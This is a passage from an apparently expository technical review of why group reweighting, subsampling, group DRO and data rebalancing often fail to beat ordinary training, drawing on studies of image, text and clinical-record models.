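The simulation by Ionescu and colleagues belongs to the second type because the groups have the same features but different risks. The gap in missed cases therefore came from an accurate model, and closing it made the model less accurate about individual patients.

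Pfohl and colleagues propose a comparison that can separate the two. The developer chooses a control variable, such as the model's score, and weights the whole population so that this variable has the same distribution as in the group of interest. The developer then compares the model's performance on the group with its performance on the weighted population. If the control variable is the score and no difference remains, a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group. Before joint balancing, the simulated model would pass this test, because a score of 50% corresponds to a 50% risk in both groups. After balancing, the same score corresponds to a 57% risk in the minority and a 48% risk in the majority, so the test should show a difference while the gap in missed cases shrinks.

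The researchers also applied the method to US census data, grouping people by race and ethnicity. Telling the model each person's group improved predictions of who had public health insurance for nearly all groups. It helped less when predicting who earned more than $50,000, where differences in the other features explained more of the gaps in performance.

A poorly fitted model can pass this comparison, so a developer still has to check that the model predicts well. The comparison also depends on the recorded labels. If doctors miss more cases in one group than in another, a model can match the records perfectly in both groups and still underestimate the first group's risk. A test that uses the same records cannot detect this, because its labels contain the same error.

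## Large networks: weights that wash out or add noise

Changing the weights on training examples may not change the model if the network is large enough to fit every example, although the cases so far assumed that it would. The weights determine which errors matter most, and a network that makes no errors on its training data has no errors to trade off against each other. Even well-chosen groups may then produce much the same model as ordinary training (ERM). Very unequal weights can also do harm by making the model depend heavily on a small number of examples.

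### Weights of 256 to 1

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They tried 17 weightings, from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, they found no clear relation between the weights and that number.

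On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The comparison is a little unfair because each of the 17 models was a majority vote of nine networks, which removes some of the randomness and could hide a small effect of the weights.

Byrd and Lipton then mislabelled 5% of the training images so that no sensible rule could match every label. The network memorised the wrong labels, and the weights still made little difference. Byrd and Lipton weighted classes rather than subgroups, but their explanation applies to any weighting.

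### Four points on a line

Training data are separable if some setting of the model's parameters classifies every example correctly. The usual loss never reaches zero on such data. Once every prediction is right, the model can still lower the loss by becoming more confident, so its parameters keep growing. The examples nearest the boundary soon account for almost all of the remaining loss. For linear classifiers, Soudry and colleagues had already proved that the boundary then tends towards the maximum-margin boundary, the one farthest from the nearest examples on either side. Its position depends on where the examples are, not on their weights in the loss.

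Suppose a single feature places three camels at −4, −3 and −2 and one cow at 2. The model has a boundary t and a steepness s, and gives an animal at x a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s(x − t))) of being a cow. Let r be the cow's weight relative to each camel's. For a steep boundary, only the nearest camel and the cow matter, and the loss is approximately:

e^(−s(t + 2)) + r · e^(−s(2 − t))

Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives the best boundary:

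t ≈ −ln(r)/(2s)

| Steepness | Equal weights | Cow weighted 3 | Cow weighted 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | −0.11 | −0.55 |
| 20 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.14 |
| 100 | 0 | −0.01 | −0.03 |

The weight affects the boundary's position only through its logarithm, which is divided by the steepness. As the steepness grows, this effect shrinks toward zero, so the boundary ends up halfway between the nearest camel and the cow whatever the weight.

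Getting there may take a very long time. The gradient that increases the steepness shrinks in proportion to e^(−2s), so reaching a steepness of 10 takes about 22,000 times as many steps as reaching 5. If there were also a camel at 3, beyond the cow, no boundary could classify every animal correctly. The steepness would then stop growing, and the weights would keep their influence.

### Why larger models did worse on minorities

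Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, tested what this means for subgroups. They weighted each combination of label and shortcut equally, which is the right grouping for the task, and varied the model's size. For CelebA they widened a network, and for Waterbirds they gave a simple classifier more features computed from a fixed, pre-trained network. The table gives the worst-group error.

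| Training | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, all sizes | over 50% | about 44% |
| Reweighted, best small model | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Reweighted, large models that fit all the training data | over 60% | 42.4% at best |

Reweighting did much better than ERM in small models, but the advantage disappeared in large ones. The CelebA figures are too rough to show whether reweighting a large model did harm. Average error, by contrast, fell as the models grew.

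Subsampling worked in large models. On CelebA, it left only 3.4% of the training data, yet a large network trained on that subset had a worst-group error of 15.1%. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the small reweighted model's 11.3% but higher than the 4.6% that large ERM models reached.

The researchers explain the difference by how many examples a network has to memorise. Training favours solutions with small parameters, and memorising an example makes the parameters larger. A large network can fit every training example by using the shortcut and memorising the examples that break it, or by using the real feature and memorising the examples where that feature is unclear. It tends towards the solution that needs less memorising.

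In one of their simulations, the shortcut holds for 90% of the 3,000 examples. The shortcut has almost no noise, while the real feature is so noisy that a rule based on it alone would be wrong about 16% of the time.

| Training data | To memorise if the model uses the shortcut | To memorise if it uses the real feature |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 examples, with any weights | 300 | about 480 |
| 600 examples, subsampled to equal groups | 300 | about 95 |

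Reweighting leaves these counts unchanged, so relying on the shortcut still requires less memorization than relying on the real feature. Subsampling reverses this by removing examples that follow the shortcut. In the simulation, the best small reweighted model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while very large ones levelled off at about 55%. When the researchers made the groups equal in size or replaced the shortcut with noise, larger models did better on the worst group. Size therefore hurts only when there is a large majority and the shortcut is clearer than the real feature.

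Sagawa and colleagues also proved a version of this for a linear model with noise features that it can use to memorise examples. With enough of these features, the worst-group error is at least two thirds, but without them a reweighted model can keep it below a quarter. The theorem requires the minority to be at most one example in 2,001, a far smaller share than in most of the data sets discussed here. In real images, a network may also prefer a shortcut because it is simpler, not because it is less noisy, and they leave that case open.

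### Group DRO ends in the same place

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, gave a formal account of why the effect of fixed weights fades. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the argument to any method that minimises a weighted average of the losses at each step, whether the weights are fixed or changing. This class contains ERM, reweighting and group DRO, so they proved that group DRO can have the same problem even though it changes its weights during training.

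Their argument is easiest to follow for a linear model with squared loss. Each training example pushes the parameters in a fixed direction set by its features, and its weight affects only the size of the push. Suppose the model predicts θ₁ + 2θ₂, both parameters start at zero, and the only training example has the target value 5. Many pairs of parameters fit this example perfectly, but every push is in the direction (1, 2), so training can only arrive at θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 2. A larger weight only makes training get there sooner. With more examples, the pushes can combine in many ways, but still only one reachable point fits all the data.

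The proof needs several assumptions:

- The model has more parameters than there are examples, and no example's features are a weighted sum of the others'.
- Each example's weight settles down to a value above zero.
- The steps are small, both methods start from the same point, and training continues indefinitely.

For squared loss, the result extends to very wide neural networks, whose outputs under the two methods become arbitrarily close. For logistic loss, which classifiers normally use, the result without regularisation covers only linear models, which tend towards the maximum-margin boundary. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that very wide networks behave more simply than ordinary ones, so the theorem shows how reweighting can fail to help but does not prove that it will fail in a particular network.

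### The cost of unequal weights

When weights do affect the model, they make it more sensitive to chance. Effective sample size is a standard measure of this:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If n independent measurements are equally noisy, their weighted average is as reliable as a plain average of n_eff measurements. With equal weights, n_eff equals n.

Take 950 examples from one group and 50 from another, weighted so that each group counts as 500. Each of the 950 has a weight of 0.526 and each of the 50 has a weight of 10. The weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 5,263, so:

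n_eff = 1,000² / 5,263 ≈ 190

The 1,000 examples now have an effective sample size of about 190, and the random error in the average is 2.3 times as large as when every example has equal weight. Subsampling reduces the effective sample size further, because it leaves 100 examples. On Waterbirds, giving each of the four groups equal total weight reduces the effective sample size from 4,795 images to about 650, compared with the 224 that subsampling keeps.

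This is one way an irrelevant grouping could do harm. If the 950 and the 50 come from two hospitals, and the hospital is unrelated to the bias, weighting the hospitals equally cuts the effective sample size by four fifths and gains nothing.

However, a smaller effective sample size (n_eff) cannot explain why resampling with random groups scored slightly below ERM in Alloula and colleagues' experiment, because those groups, like the ones based on the bystander attribute, were about equal in size. Splitting the 60,000 digits into four random groups would lower n_eff by only about three images. The groupings that gave the best results lower it far more, to 44% of the data when weighting by shortcut and label, and to 29% when the bystander is added.

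Group DRO can produce unequal weights even when the groups are equal in size, but the weights have to be very unequal to reduce n_eff much. If one of four equal groups has 40% of the weight and the others have 20% each, n_eff is 89% of the sample size. It falls below half if one group has 70% and the others have 10% each.

The formula can also greatly overstate how much weighting hurts a neural network. In the heart-scan study, it implies that giving the 4,221 White people and the 15 Black people equal total weight would make the data only as informative as a sample of about 60 people. Yet oversampling the Black subjects raised the model's score on them and hardly changed its score on the White subjects. A flexible network can learn from thousands of examples with small weights, whereas an average cannot. Weights that have washed out completely should not add this kind of noise either, because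 the final model no longer depends on them.

### Keeping the weights effective

In the line example, the weights matter as long as the boundary is not too steep. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, can limit the steepness. Sagawa and colleagues found that a strong penalty greatly reduced the worst-group error of large reweighted models, but ERM models still had high worst-group error. The penalty had to be strong enough to stop the model from fitting all its training data, which raised average error. On CelebA, a small model still did best.

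Zhai and colleagues prove a matching result for wide networks with squared loss. If a regularised model's training loss still falls below a small number ε, its outputs differ from those of unregularised ERM by at most order √ε. They also trained a linear model on six images of digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, reweighting and group DRO all reached the same parameters with a regularisation penalty of 0.1, but not with a penalty of 10.

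Byrd and Lipton likewise found that L2 regularisation restored some of the effect of the weights. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not, presumably because it does not keep the parameters small. Byrd and Lipton object to the L2 remedy because it makes the strength of the weighting depend on a setting that developers choose for other reasons.

Stopping training early also limits the steepness. Developers typically fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes through the data, but in Byrd and Lipton's experiment the most extreme weightings took more than 100 passes to settle. Training for many models in use therefore ends long before their weights wash out, which makes the washing-out argument less relevant to short fine-tuning. However, Zhai and colleagues point to benchmark studies in which reweighting methods did not significantly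 beat ERM even with early stopping.

Subsampling needs neither remedy, but the smallest group must have enough examples. On UrbanCars, subsampling left 80 images, which was too few. With careful tuning, the choice between subsampling and reweighting may matter less than the 2020 results suggest. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a library for testing robustness, reports that later work found both resampling and reweighting competitive on common benchmarks.

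A developer can also change the loss function so that the final boundary depends on the group. Zhai and colleagues discuss two ways to do this:

- *Scale the model's score differently for each group.* In the line example, multiplying the cow's score by a third inside the loss makes the boundary settle three times as far from the cow as from the nearest camel, at −1. Adding a constant to the score instead has only a temporary effect, like a weight.
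- *Use a loss that falls more slowly for confident predictions.* If the loss falls as a power of the score, with exponent α, the steepness cancels out of the calculation. For the cow and the nearest camel alone, the ratio of their distances from the boundary tends to r^(1/(α + 1)). With α = 2 and a weight of 8, the boundary settles twice as far from the cow as from the camel.

These changes let the groups affect the model even after long training, but the decision boundary moves in a useful direction only if the groups capture the bias.

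### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a network can learn the right features for recognising birds and still misclassify them because its final layer gives too much weight to the background. Their ERM network for Waterbirds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. When they trained on data where the background always matched the bird, the figures were 38.4% and 94%.

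They therefore retrained only that layer on a small held-out set in which all groups are equally common. The next table gives worst-group accuracy, plus average accuracy for ERM and the retrained network.

| Data set | ERM, worst | Group DRO, worst | Retrained, worst | ERM, average | Retrained, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
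| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 77.7% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 69.9% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Retraining did about as well as group DRO on three of the four data sets, without needing group labels for the training data. Average accuracy fell, as in earlier cases where a model stopped relying on a shortcut. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves such a trade-off for regression.

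The method depends on the network having learned the real feature. In a test with two pictures stacked in one image, the researchers could recover the harder picture's label from the network's features in most cases, but not when the shortcut was a simple digit that always matched the label and the real feature was a photograph of a car or truck.

The benefit of last-layer retraining also depends on the held-out data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that retraining improved greatly on ERM when the held-out set had better group balance than the training set, but did not improve on it when the balance was the same. Earlier studies had reported gains even with held-out data as unbalanced as the training set. Hill and colleagues first suspected that the new layer was finding a maximum-margin boundary on features the network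 had not already memorised, but their experiments did not support this because training approached that boundary extremely slowly. Wrong group labels reduce the benefit, as the earlier work on label noise showed.

Weights can work in the last layer because it has few parameters and often cannot fit all of the held-out data. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out how large they should be for two classes whose features follow bell curves, with squared loss. Let π be the rarer class's share of the data and δ the number of features divided by the number of examples. The weight on the rarer class that makes the two error rates equal is:

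(1 − π)/π + [(1 − π)/π − 1] · δ/(2π − δ)

The first term is the usual balancing weight. With a 20% minority and five examples per feature (δ = 0.2), the usual weight is 4, but the formula gives 7. If δ is 2π or more, no weight can make the error rates equal, so with a 5% minority the developer needs more than ten examples per feature.

Their formulas also allow a direct comparison with ERM. For a 20% minority, with class averages two standard deviations from the midpoint between them, the error on the worse class is about 9.4% with ERM, 9.1% with subsampling and 5.5% with the best weight. This reverses the ranking in Sagawa and colleagues' large models, because here the model cannot memorise the data, so weights reduce the error and discarding data increases it. The harm from balancing follows the effective sample size, n_eff, exactly, since the error depends on the number of features divided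 by n_eff. With equal total weights, n_eff is 64% of the data, and after subsampling it is 40%. In tests on CelebA, Stromberg and colleagues likewise found that the best weight was larger when they had fewer examples.

### Fine-tuned language models

Recent results with large pre-trained models differ somewhat from the older pattern. *STaR-DRO* compared ordinary fine-tuning with group DRO on four Llama language models that classified passages in messages between patients and clinicians. The scores are F1 for the main code. F1 combines the share of predicted codes that are right with the share of true codes the model finds.

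| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary fine-tuning | Group DRO | STaR-DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 77.9 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| 3 billion | 78.9 | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| 8 billion | 78.6 | 76.9 | 79.8 |
| 70 billion | 79.2 | 80.0 | 81.5 |

Group DRO did worse than ordinary fine-tuning in the three smaller models and slightly better in the largest. Noise is a more plausible explanation than weights washing out, which would have left the scores about equal. Training was also short, with only three passes and group DRO active in the last two. The smaller models processed three examples at a time, but there were nine groups, one for each code, so each update gave a poor estimate of which codes were hardest. The scores have no standard deviations, and differences of one or two points could partly be chance.

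Tests on the 3-billion-parameter model fit this explanation. The full STaR-DRO method raised the score by 1.13 points over ordinary fine-tuning. Without its running average of each group's loss, the gain was 0.07. Without the limits that keep it from reducing the weight of easy groups, the score was 0.55 points below ordinary fine-tuning. Stronger regularisation also lowered the validation loss for all nine codes and narrowed the range across them from about 0.12 to 0.08.

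The step size, which controls how quickly the group weights respond to losses, can produce either kind of failure. Standard group DRO multiplies each group's weight by e^(νL) at every update, where L is the group's loss and ν is the step size. If two groups' losses stayed at 0.5 and 0.3 for 1,000 updates, the ratio of their weights would reach 1.2 with a step size of 0.001, 7.4 with 0.01 and nearly 500 million with 0.1. *STaR-DRO* reports that, with its own update rule, steps that were too small left the weights almost equal, so training resembled ERM, while steps that were too large put nearly all the weight on a single group. The rarest code had only 26 annotations in the whole collection, so a method that put nearly all the weight on that code would be learning from very little data.

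## Pre-trained models: when changing the group balance has no effect

Developers often take a pre-trained network and adapt only its last layer to their task. Reweighting the data can change a last layer, as the retraining experiments showed, but it has little effect if the network already treats two groups alike. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Invariance and Allocation*, tested how much a group's share of the fine-tuning data affects accuracy on that group. For some groups, accuracy hardly changed whether they supplied all of the data or none of it.

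### Eleven mixtures of two groups

The researchers trained a network on a random part of a data set, then fine-tuned its last layer on new data from two groups, such as men and women. They varied each group's share of the new data from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, keeping the total number of examples the same. They ran each of the eleven mixtures nine times, using three starting networks and three splits of the data.

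They used four data sets: coloured MNIST digits (even or odd), MIMIC-CXR chest X-rays (fluid around the lung), HAM10000 skin images (malignant or benign) and CivilComments (toxic or not). They compared 25 pairs of groups, including one random split of each data set as a control.

To measure sensitivity, they fitted a straight line to each group's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positives and on negatives) against its share of the data, then averaged the two slopes. A slope of 0.05 means that a group's balanced accuracy rises by about five percentage points as its share goes from 0% to 100%. The table gives some of these slopes, and others from a second experiment in which they fine-tuned the whole network.

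| Data set and attribute | Last layer | Whole network |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays: race | −0.002 | −0.003 |
| X-rays: sex | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| X-rays: frontal or side view | 0.001 | 0.034 |
| X-rays: portable or fixed scanner | 0.014 | 0.026 |
| Skin: sex | 0.004 | 0.058 |
| Skin: source of the images | 0.020 | 0.129 |
| Comments: before or after 2017 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| Comments: mentions sexual orientation | 0.000 | 0.094 |
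| *Random splits, range over the three data sets* | *−0.001 to 0.001* | *−0.010 to 0.008* |

A random split should have a slope of zero, so whole-network slopes of up to about 0.01 may be noise. In the last layer, only three of the 19 real attributes in these data sets had an accuracy slope of 0.01 or more.

Changing the sex balance of the training data made little difference on the X-rays, which fits the earlier finding that models trained only on women still detected pneumothorax better in men. It mattered more for skin images. *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) also reports a substantial performance gap between male and female patients when all or nearly all of the training patients were male, but similar performance for both sexes when the data were balanced or mostly female.

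On average, the loss changed about twice as steeply between 0 and 10% and between 90 and 100% as over the whole range, which the straight lines do not show. A group's first few examples therefore seem to affect the loss more than later ones.

### Three usual reasons for rebalancing

Developers tend to rebalance because a group is rare, the model does badly on it, or its labels are very uneven. Alloula and colleagues checked whether any of these factors predicted which groups gained from a larger share. They correlated each factor with the slope of the group's loss, which is negative when more data helps.

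| Correlation with the loss slope | X-rays | Skin images | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's share of the first training set | 0.06 | −0.10 | 0.59 |
| Accuracy before fine-tuning | 0.52 (p = 0.01) | 0.06 | 0.93 (p < 0.001) |
| Class imbalance | −0.19 | 0.03 | −0.95 (p < 0.001) |

None of the three predictors worked in every data set, and rarity was not significant in any. Some groups that made up less than a fifth of the first training set gained nothing from a larger share. Low accuracy was some guide, since groups on which the model did badly gained more in the comments and, to some extent, in the X-rays. The comments had only 12 groups, in six pairs, so the very high correlations there rest on few independent cases.

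The digit experiment shows more clearly what the usual reasons miss. The researchers divided the digits once by colour (red or green) and once by value (below five, or five and over). In both divisions, the two groups were equally common, had the same proportion of even digits, and were classified equally accurately at the start. Changing the share of each colour made almost no difference, but accuracy on the low or high digits dropped sharply as their share fell. Colour is irrelevant to a digit's shape, so a network trained only on red digits can still classify green ones, whereas a network trained without any 7s has no examples from which to learn that 7 is odd.

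### Why similar features limit the effect

Alloula and colleagues propose the latent separation hypothesis as an explanation. Under this hypothesis, a group's share of the training data matters to the extent that the groups' latent representations (the numbers in the network's second-to-last layer) differ among examples with the same label. If images of men and women with fluid around the lung produce the same numbers, adding an image of a woman has the same effect on the last layer as adding an image of a man.

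As in the experiment with fifteen groupings, they measure the difference by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in shares. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap, and equals the largest difference between the two distributions in the probability of any event. Suppose the features of X-rays with fluid come in three types, which make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the frontal views and 47%, 31% and 22% of the side views. The distance is then ½ (0.03 + 0.01 + 0.02) = 0.03.

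Theorem 5.3 of the paper concerns two models that share the same features but have different last layers. Let A′ and A″ be their overall balanced accuracies, and A′(g) and A″(g) their balanced accuracies on group g. If the distance between the two groups is at most ε for each label, then:

|A′(g) − A″(g)| ≤ 2ε + |A′ − A″|

With a distance of 0.03 and overall accuracies that differ by 0.01, accuracy on either group can change by at most 2 × 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.07, or seven points. (An earlier version of the theorem had 4ε, which would allow 13.)

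The proof uses the fact that a last layer divides the possible features into two regions, one classified as positive and the other as negative. Since the groups' features are so similar, the share of a group's positives that lands in the positive region is within ε of the share for everyone, and the same holds for negatives. If ε is 3 percentage points, a model that is 80% accurate overall must therefore be between 77% and 83% accurate on the group, and a second model that is 81% accurate overall must be between 78% and 84%. The two models' accuracies on the group can therefore differ by at most 7 points, when one is 77% and the other 84%.

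A step in the proof gives a tighter limit for larger groups. A group that makes up a share π of the test examples with a given label differs from the whole population by at most (1 − π)ε. For a group that makes up half of the test examples with each label, the limit in the example falls from seven points to four.

The proof does not use the training data, so the limit covers any method of choosing the last layer, including reweighting and group DRO. It also follows that the two groups' accuracies under any single model differ by at most ε. When the two groups' features are nearly the same, the accuracy gap is therefore small, and no weighting can change accuracy much on one group without also changing it on the other.

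A large distance, however, allows balancing to have a large effect but does not guarantee one, and it does not show whether balancing would help or harm. The estimated distance between low and high digits was 0.17, about twice that between red and green. A distance of 0.17 allows a change of 34 points even if overall accuracy stays the same.

### How well separation predicts sensitivity

Alloula and colleagues also tested whether separation predicts the size of the effect. In the X-rays, skin images and comments, they found a significant correlation between the distance and the slope of the loss. The correlation persisted when they fine-tuned the whole network and when they trained from scratch, where the slopes were about ten times as steep as with last-layer training.

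Differences in prevalence could also explain part of this. Fluid is present in 35% of the X-rays from portable scanners but 11% of those from fixed ones, so changing the mixture of scanners also changes how common positive labels are. Based on the paper's tables, the difference in prevalence between two groups correlates with the size of the last-layer loss slope at about 0.8 in the X-rays and skin images, and 0.97 in the comments. A last layer that only learned the new prevalence would produce such slopes. But prevalence can't explain the result for the digits, where it was equal across groups. Learning the new prevalence also wouldn't change how the model ranks examples, yet AUC, which depends only on ranking, rose with a group's share for several attributes when the whole network was trained. Separation probably does matter, but the correlations with it overstate the evidence.

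The position of skin lesions does not fit the hypothesis well. Lesions on the trunk and lesions on the limbs were about as hard to separate as random groups, and were malignant at almost the same rate. Yet fine-tuning the whole network gave a slope of 0.082, larger than the slope for sex.

Errors in the distance estimates may explain this. The researchers sorted each feature's values into 50 bins, calculated a distance for each feature separately and averaged the results. With few images, this method gives a distance above zero even when the true distance is zero. The skin test set had 1,000 images, 175 of them malignant. If the images were spread evenly over the bins, two random halves of the malignant images would appear to be about 0.41 apart and two random halves of the benign images about 0.20, an average of 0.30. The paper reports distances above 0.25 for every division of the skin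 images, including the random one.

Measuring the distance one feature at a time can also hide differences between groups. Suppose two features are each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and they always agree in one group and always disagree in the other. The distance between the groups is zero for each feature alone, but the pair identifies the group perfectly. The theorem requires the distance for all features together, so a limit calculated from the averages may not hold.

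To test whether separation causes sensitivity, the researchers trained an X-ray network with a penalty that pulled together the average features of frontal and side views with the same label. Across five attributes that had been far apart, the mean distance fell by 13%, from 0.995 to 0.87, and the accuracy slope fell from 0.010 to 0.000, as the hypothesis predicts. However, a distance of 0.87 is still so large that the theorem sets no limit on the change. Overall accuracy also dropped from 79.4% to 73.7%. The penalty may have removed useful information, which could make the last layer less responsive to any change in the data.

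### Two radiology models

The most practical test used two networks that others had pre-trained on more than a million images each, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2. Alloula and colleagues kept the networks fixed and trained a single layer on 16,000 chest X-rays. In both networks, images from different views or scanners were farthest apart, followed by images of patients who differed in age, sex and ethnicity.

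The effect of balancing followed the same order. When the groups were views or scanner types, moving from data on only one group to an even split raised the average accuracy of the two groups by more than two points with CheXagent and more than three with RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2. Balancing by sex or race made little difference. The correlations between distance and sensitivity were between 0.60 and 0.95. With LoRA, which fine-tunes a network through small added matrices, the correlation was 0.78, and balancing by view gained about three points while balancing by sex gained none. A developer with a limited budget would therefore do better to collect the missing views than to balance the data by sex.

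These gains are relative to leaving one group out, which ordinary training (ERM) rarely does. In MIMIC-CXR, 35% of the images are already side views. By the whole-network slope of 0.034, raising that to 50% would improve accuracy on side views by about half a point and reduce accuracy on frontal views by the same amount. If both lines were straight with the same slope, average accuracy would not change. The gain from an even split comes from the steeper ends of the range, where one group is almost absent. Comments that mention sexual orientation are a better candidate for rebalancing because they make up only 3% of the data. By the same calculation, raising them to half would add about 4.4 points to accuracy on those comments.

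Even that would require new comments. Reweighting can only repeat those already in the data, which may not have the same effect. Hill and colleagues compared a model whose last layer was retrained with equal group weights to one trained on balanced labels alone. The equal group weights made results worse on MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, and slightly lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. They suspect that on MultiNLI the weights gave too much influence to noisy minority-group examples.

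Separation alone also does not establish a disparity. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) compared features from different layers of Rad-DINO, a related network. Features from early layers predicted race least well, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.88 against about 0.95 for late layers, but gave the largest performance gaps. This is compatible with the theorem, since even the early features separated the races well enough to allow large gaps. The study did not vary the group shares.

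Balancing the pre-training data may also do little. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray classifiers built on public networks. Within each of two hospitals, none had a significant difference in AUC between racial groups. But with the same decision threshold for everyone, false positive rates differed significantly in 107 of the classifiers at one hospital, by a median of 12 percentage points, and in 54 at the other, by a median of 6. The pattern was the same in another 299 classifiers, some of which used networks pre-trained on racially balanced data. Such a gap can arise when scores are higher overall in one group, which a developer can address by adjusting the threshold, without retraining.

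### Predicting the effect from group sizes

An older approach works from the number of examples and ignores the features. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, modelled the loss on group g as:

loss(g) ≈ σ² n(g)^(−p) + τ² n^(−q) + δ

Here n(g) is the number of examples from the group and n is the total. The first term shrinks only with data from the group itself, the second shrinks with data from any group, and δ is a floor that more data cannot lower. σ, τ and δ can differ between groups. If σ is zero for every group, all mixtures are equally good. Sex in the chest X-rays resembles this case.

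Otherwise, average loss is lowest when each group's share of the mixture is proportional to (γσ²)^(1/(p+1)), where γ is the group's share of the population. For a 10% minority, with p = 1 and the same σ in both groups, the best share is √0.1/(√0.1 + √0.9) = 25%. Over-representing a minority can therefore improve the average loss as well, but an even split gives the minority more than the share that minimizes it.

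Experiments on five data sets compared ERM with weighting each group by its share of the population and, for the two image tasks, with group DRO. Weighting and group DRO helped most when one group was almost absent from the training data, and their advantage shrank as the mix of groups in the data approached the best one. Weighting had little effect on predicting who would complete an online course or earn more than $50,000, and it increased the loss on predicting book ratings. Training on the right mix helped more than using weights to correct a poor one.

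The formula is hard to estimate. Rolf and colleagues fitted it to pilot samples of 5,000 book reviews and used it to choose a mixture for 40,000 new ones. Across ten pilots, the recommended share ranged from 0.002% to 82%. When Alloula and colleagues fitted the same formula to men and women in the X-rays, one estimate of τ was 3,137 with a standard deviation of 13,746. They attribute this to groups whose loss does not fall as their share rises, which leaves no curve to fit. Measuring separation avoids training dozens of models but gives a less specific answer.

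The formula also assumes that more data never hurts, but Rolf and colleagues found an exception. Of their 16,965 skin images, 7,401 came from one study, SONIC, and all of those were benign. Leaving SONIC out raised the AUC from 0.890 to 0.905 on images from the other studies.

### Adding patients from other hospitals

Hospitals that want more data on a minority often have to get it from elsewhere, and adding it changes more than the group's share. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) studied the effect of adding new data, rather than reweighting existing data, using intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals in the eICU database. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 patients, tested it on 400, and then added to the training data either 1,000 patients from another hospital or up to 1,000 patients from a single racial group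 at that other hospital. They repeated this with three types of model.

Accuracy for a racial group did not reliably improve when the group made up a larger share of the data, when the data included more of its patients, or when the source hospital was more similar. The only exception was one type of neural network, for which all three factors were significant for Black patients. The choice of hospital still affected accuracy a good deal. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for the best, median and worst additions, with and without calibration, a later correction that matches predicted risks to observed rates.

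| | Black | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best addition | +4.2 | +2.3 | +6.1 |
| Median addition | +0.6 | +0.7 | +1.2 |
| Worst addition | −4.1 | −3.4 | −3.4 |
| Best, calibrated | +3.4 | +2.8 | +8.7 |
| Median, calibrated | +1.5 | +2.2 | +0.1 |
| Worst, calibrated | −5.9 | +1.2 | −13.0 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that calibration improves the worst outcomes, but in their table it improves them only for White patients and makes them worse for the other two groups.

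Some of the spread is probably chance. At one hospital, 41 of 2,762 patients were Black, so a test set of 400 would contain about six, and one patient would change the accuracy for Black patients by 17 points. Samples this small could also hide a real benefit from a larger share.

The researchers repeated the analysis on MIMIC-IV, with emergency, elective and urgent admissions at one Boston hospital as the three sources, and again report no significant correlations. However, the tables behind this result pair each racial group's share with the accuracy change of a different group. When the columns are matched correctly, the correlation between share and accuracy is about 0.8 for Asian patients and 0.5 for White patients, and negative for the other three groups. Each correlation is based on nine data points, too few for the second data set to confirm or contradict the first.

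Accuracy did track mean discrepancy, the difference between the share of a group that the model predicts to be positive and the share that actually is. Additions that reduced the discrepancy tended to improve accuracy on minority groups. Part of this relationship is arithmetic, because the error rate can never be lower than the discrepancy. For example, a model that misses 12 cases among 100 patients and raises 2 false alarms has a discrepancy of 10 percentage points and an error rate of 14%. To calculate the discrepancy, a developer needs labelled patients from the group and a newly trained model for each candidate hospital, which are enough to compare the accuracies directly.

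## Benchmarks in which ordinary training holds its own

Most of the experiments so far isolate one reason why group-based mitigation succeeds or fails. Benchmarks measure how often it beats ordinary training (ERM) across many methods and data sets under the same rules. It seldom does so reliably on medical images or tables of personal records, but it often does on data with a strong, labelled shortcut, sometimes by a wide margin.

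### Eleven methods on ten medical data sets

*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) compared ERM with ten other methods on ten collections of medical images, which ranged from 110 brain scans to 370,955 chest X-rays. It grouped patients by age, sex, race or skin type, one attribute at a time. Eight of the ten methods use these groups. These eight include resampling, group DRO, DomainInd (a separate output layer for each group) and several methods that remove group information from the network's features. The other two, SWAD and SAM, use no groups and train the network so that it still works when its parameters change slightly.

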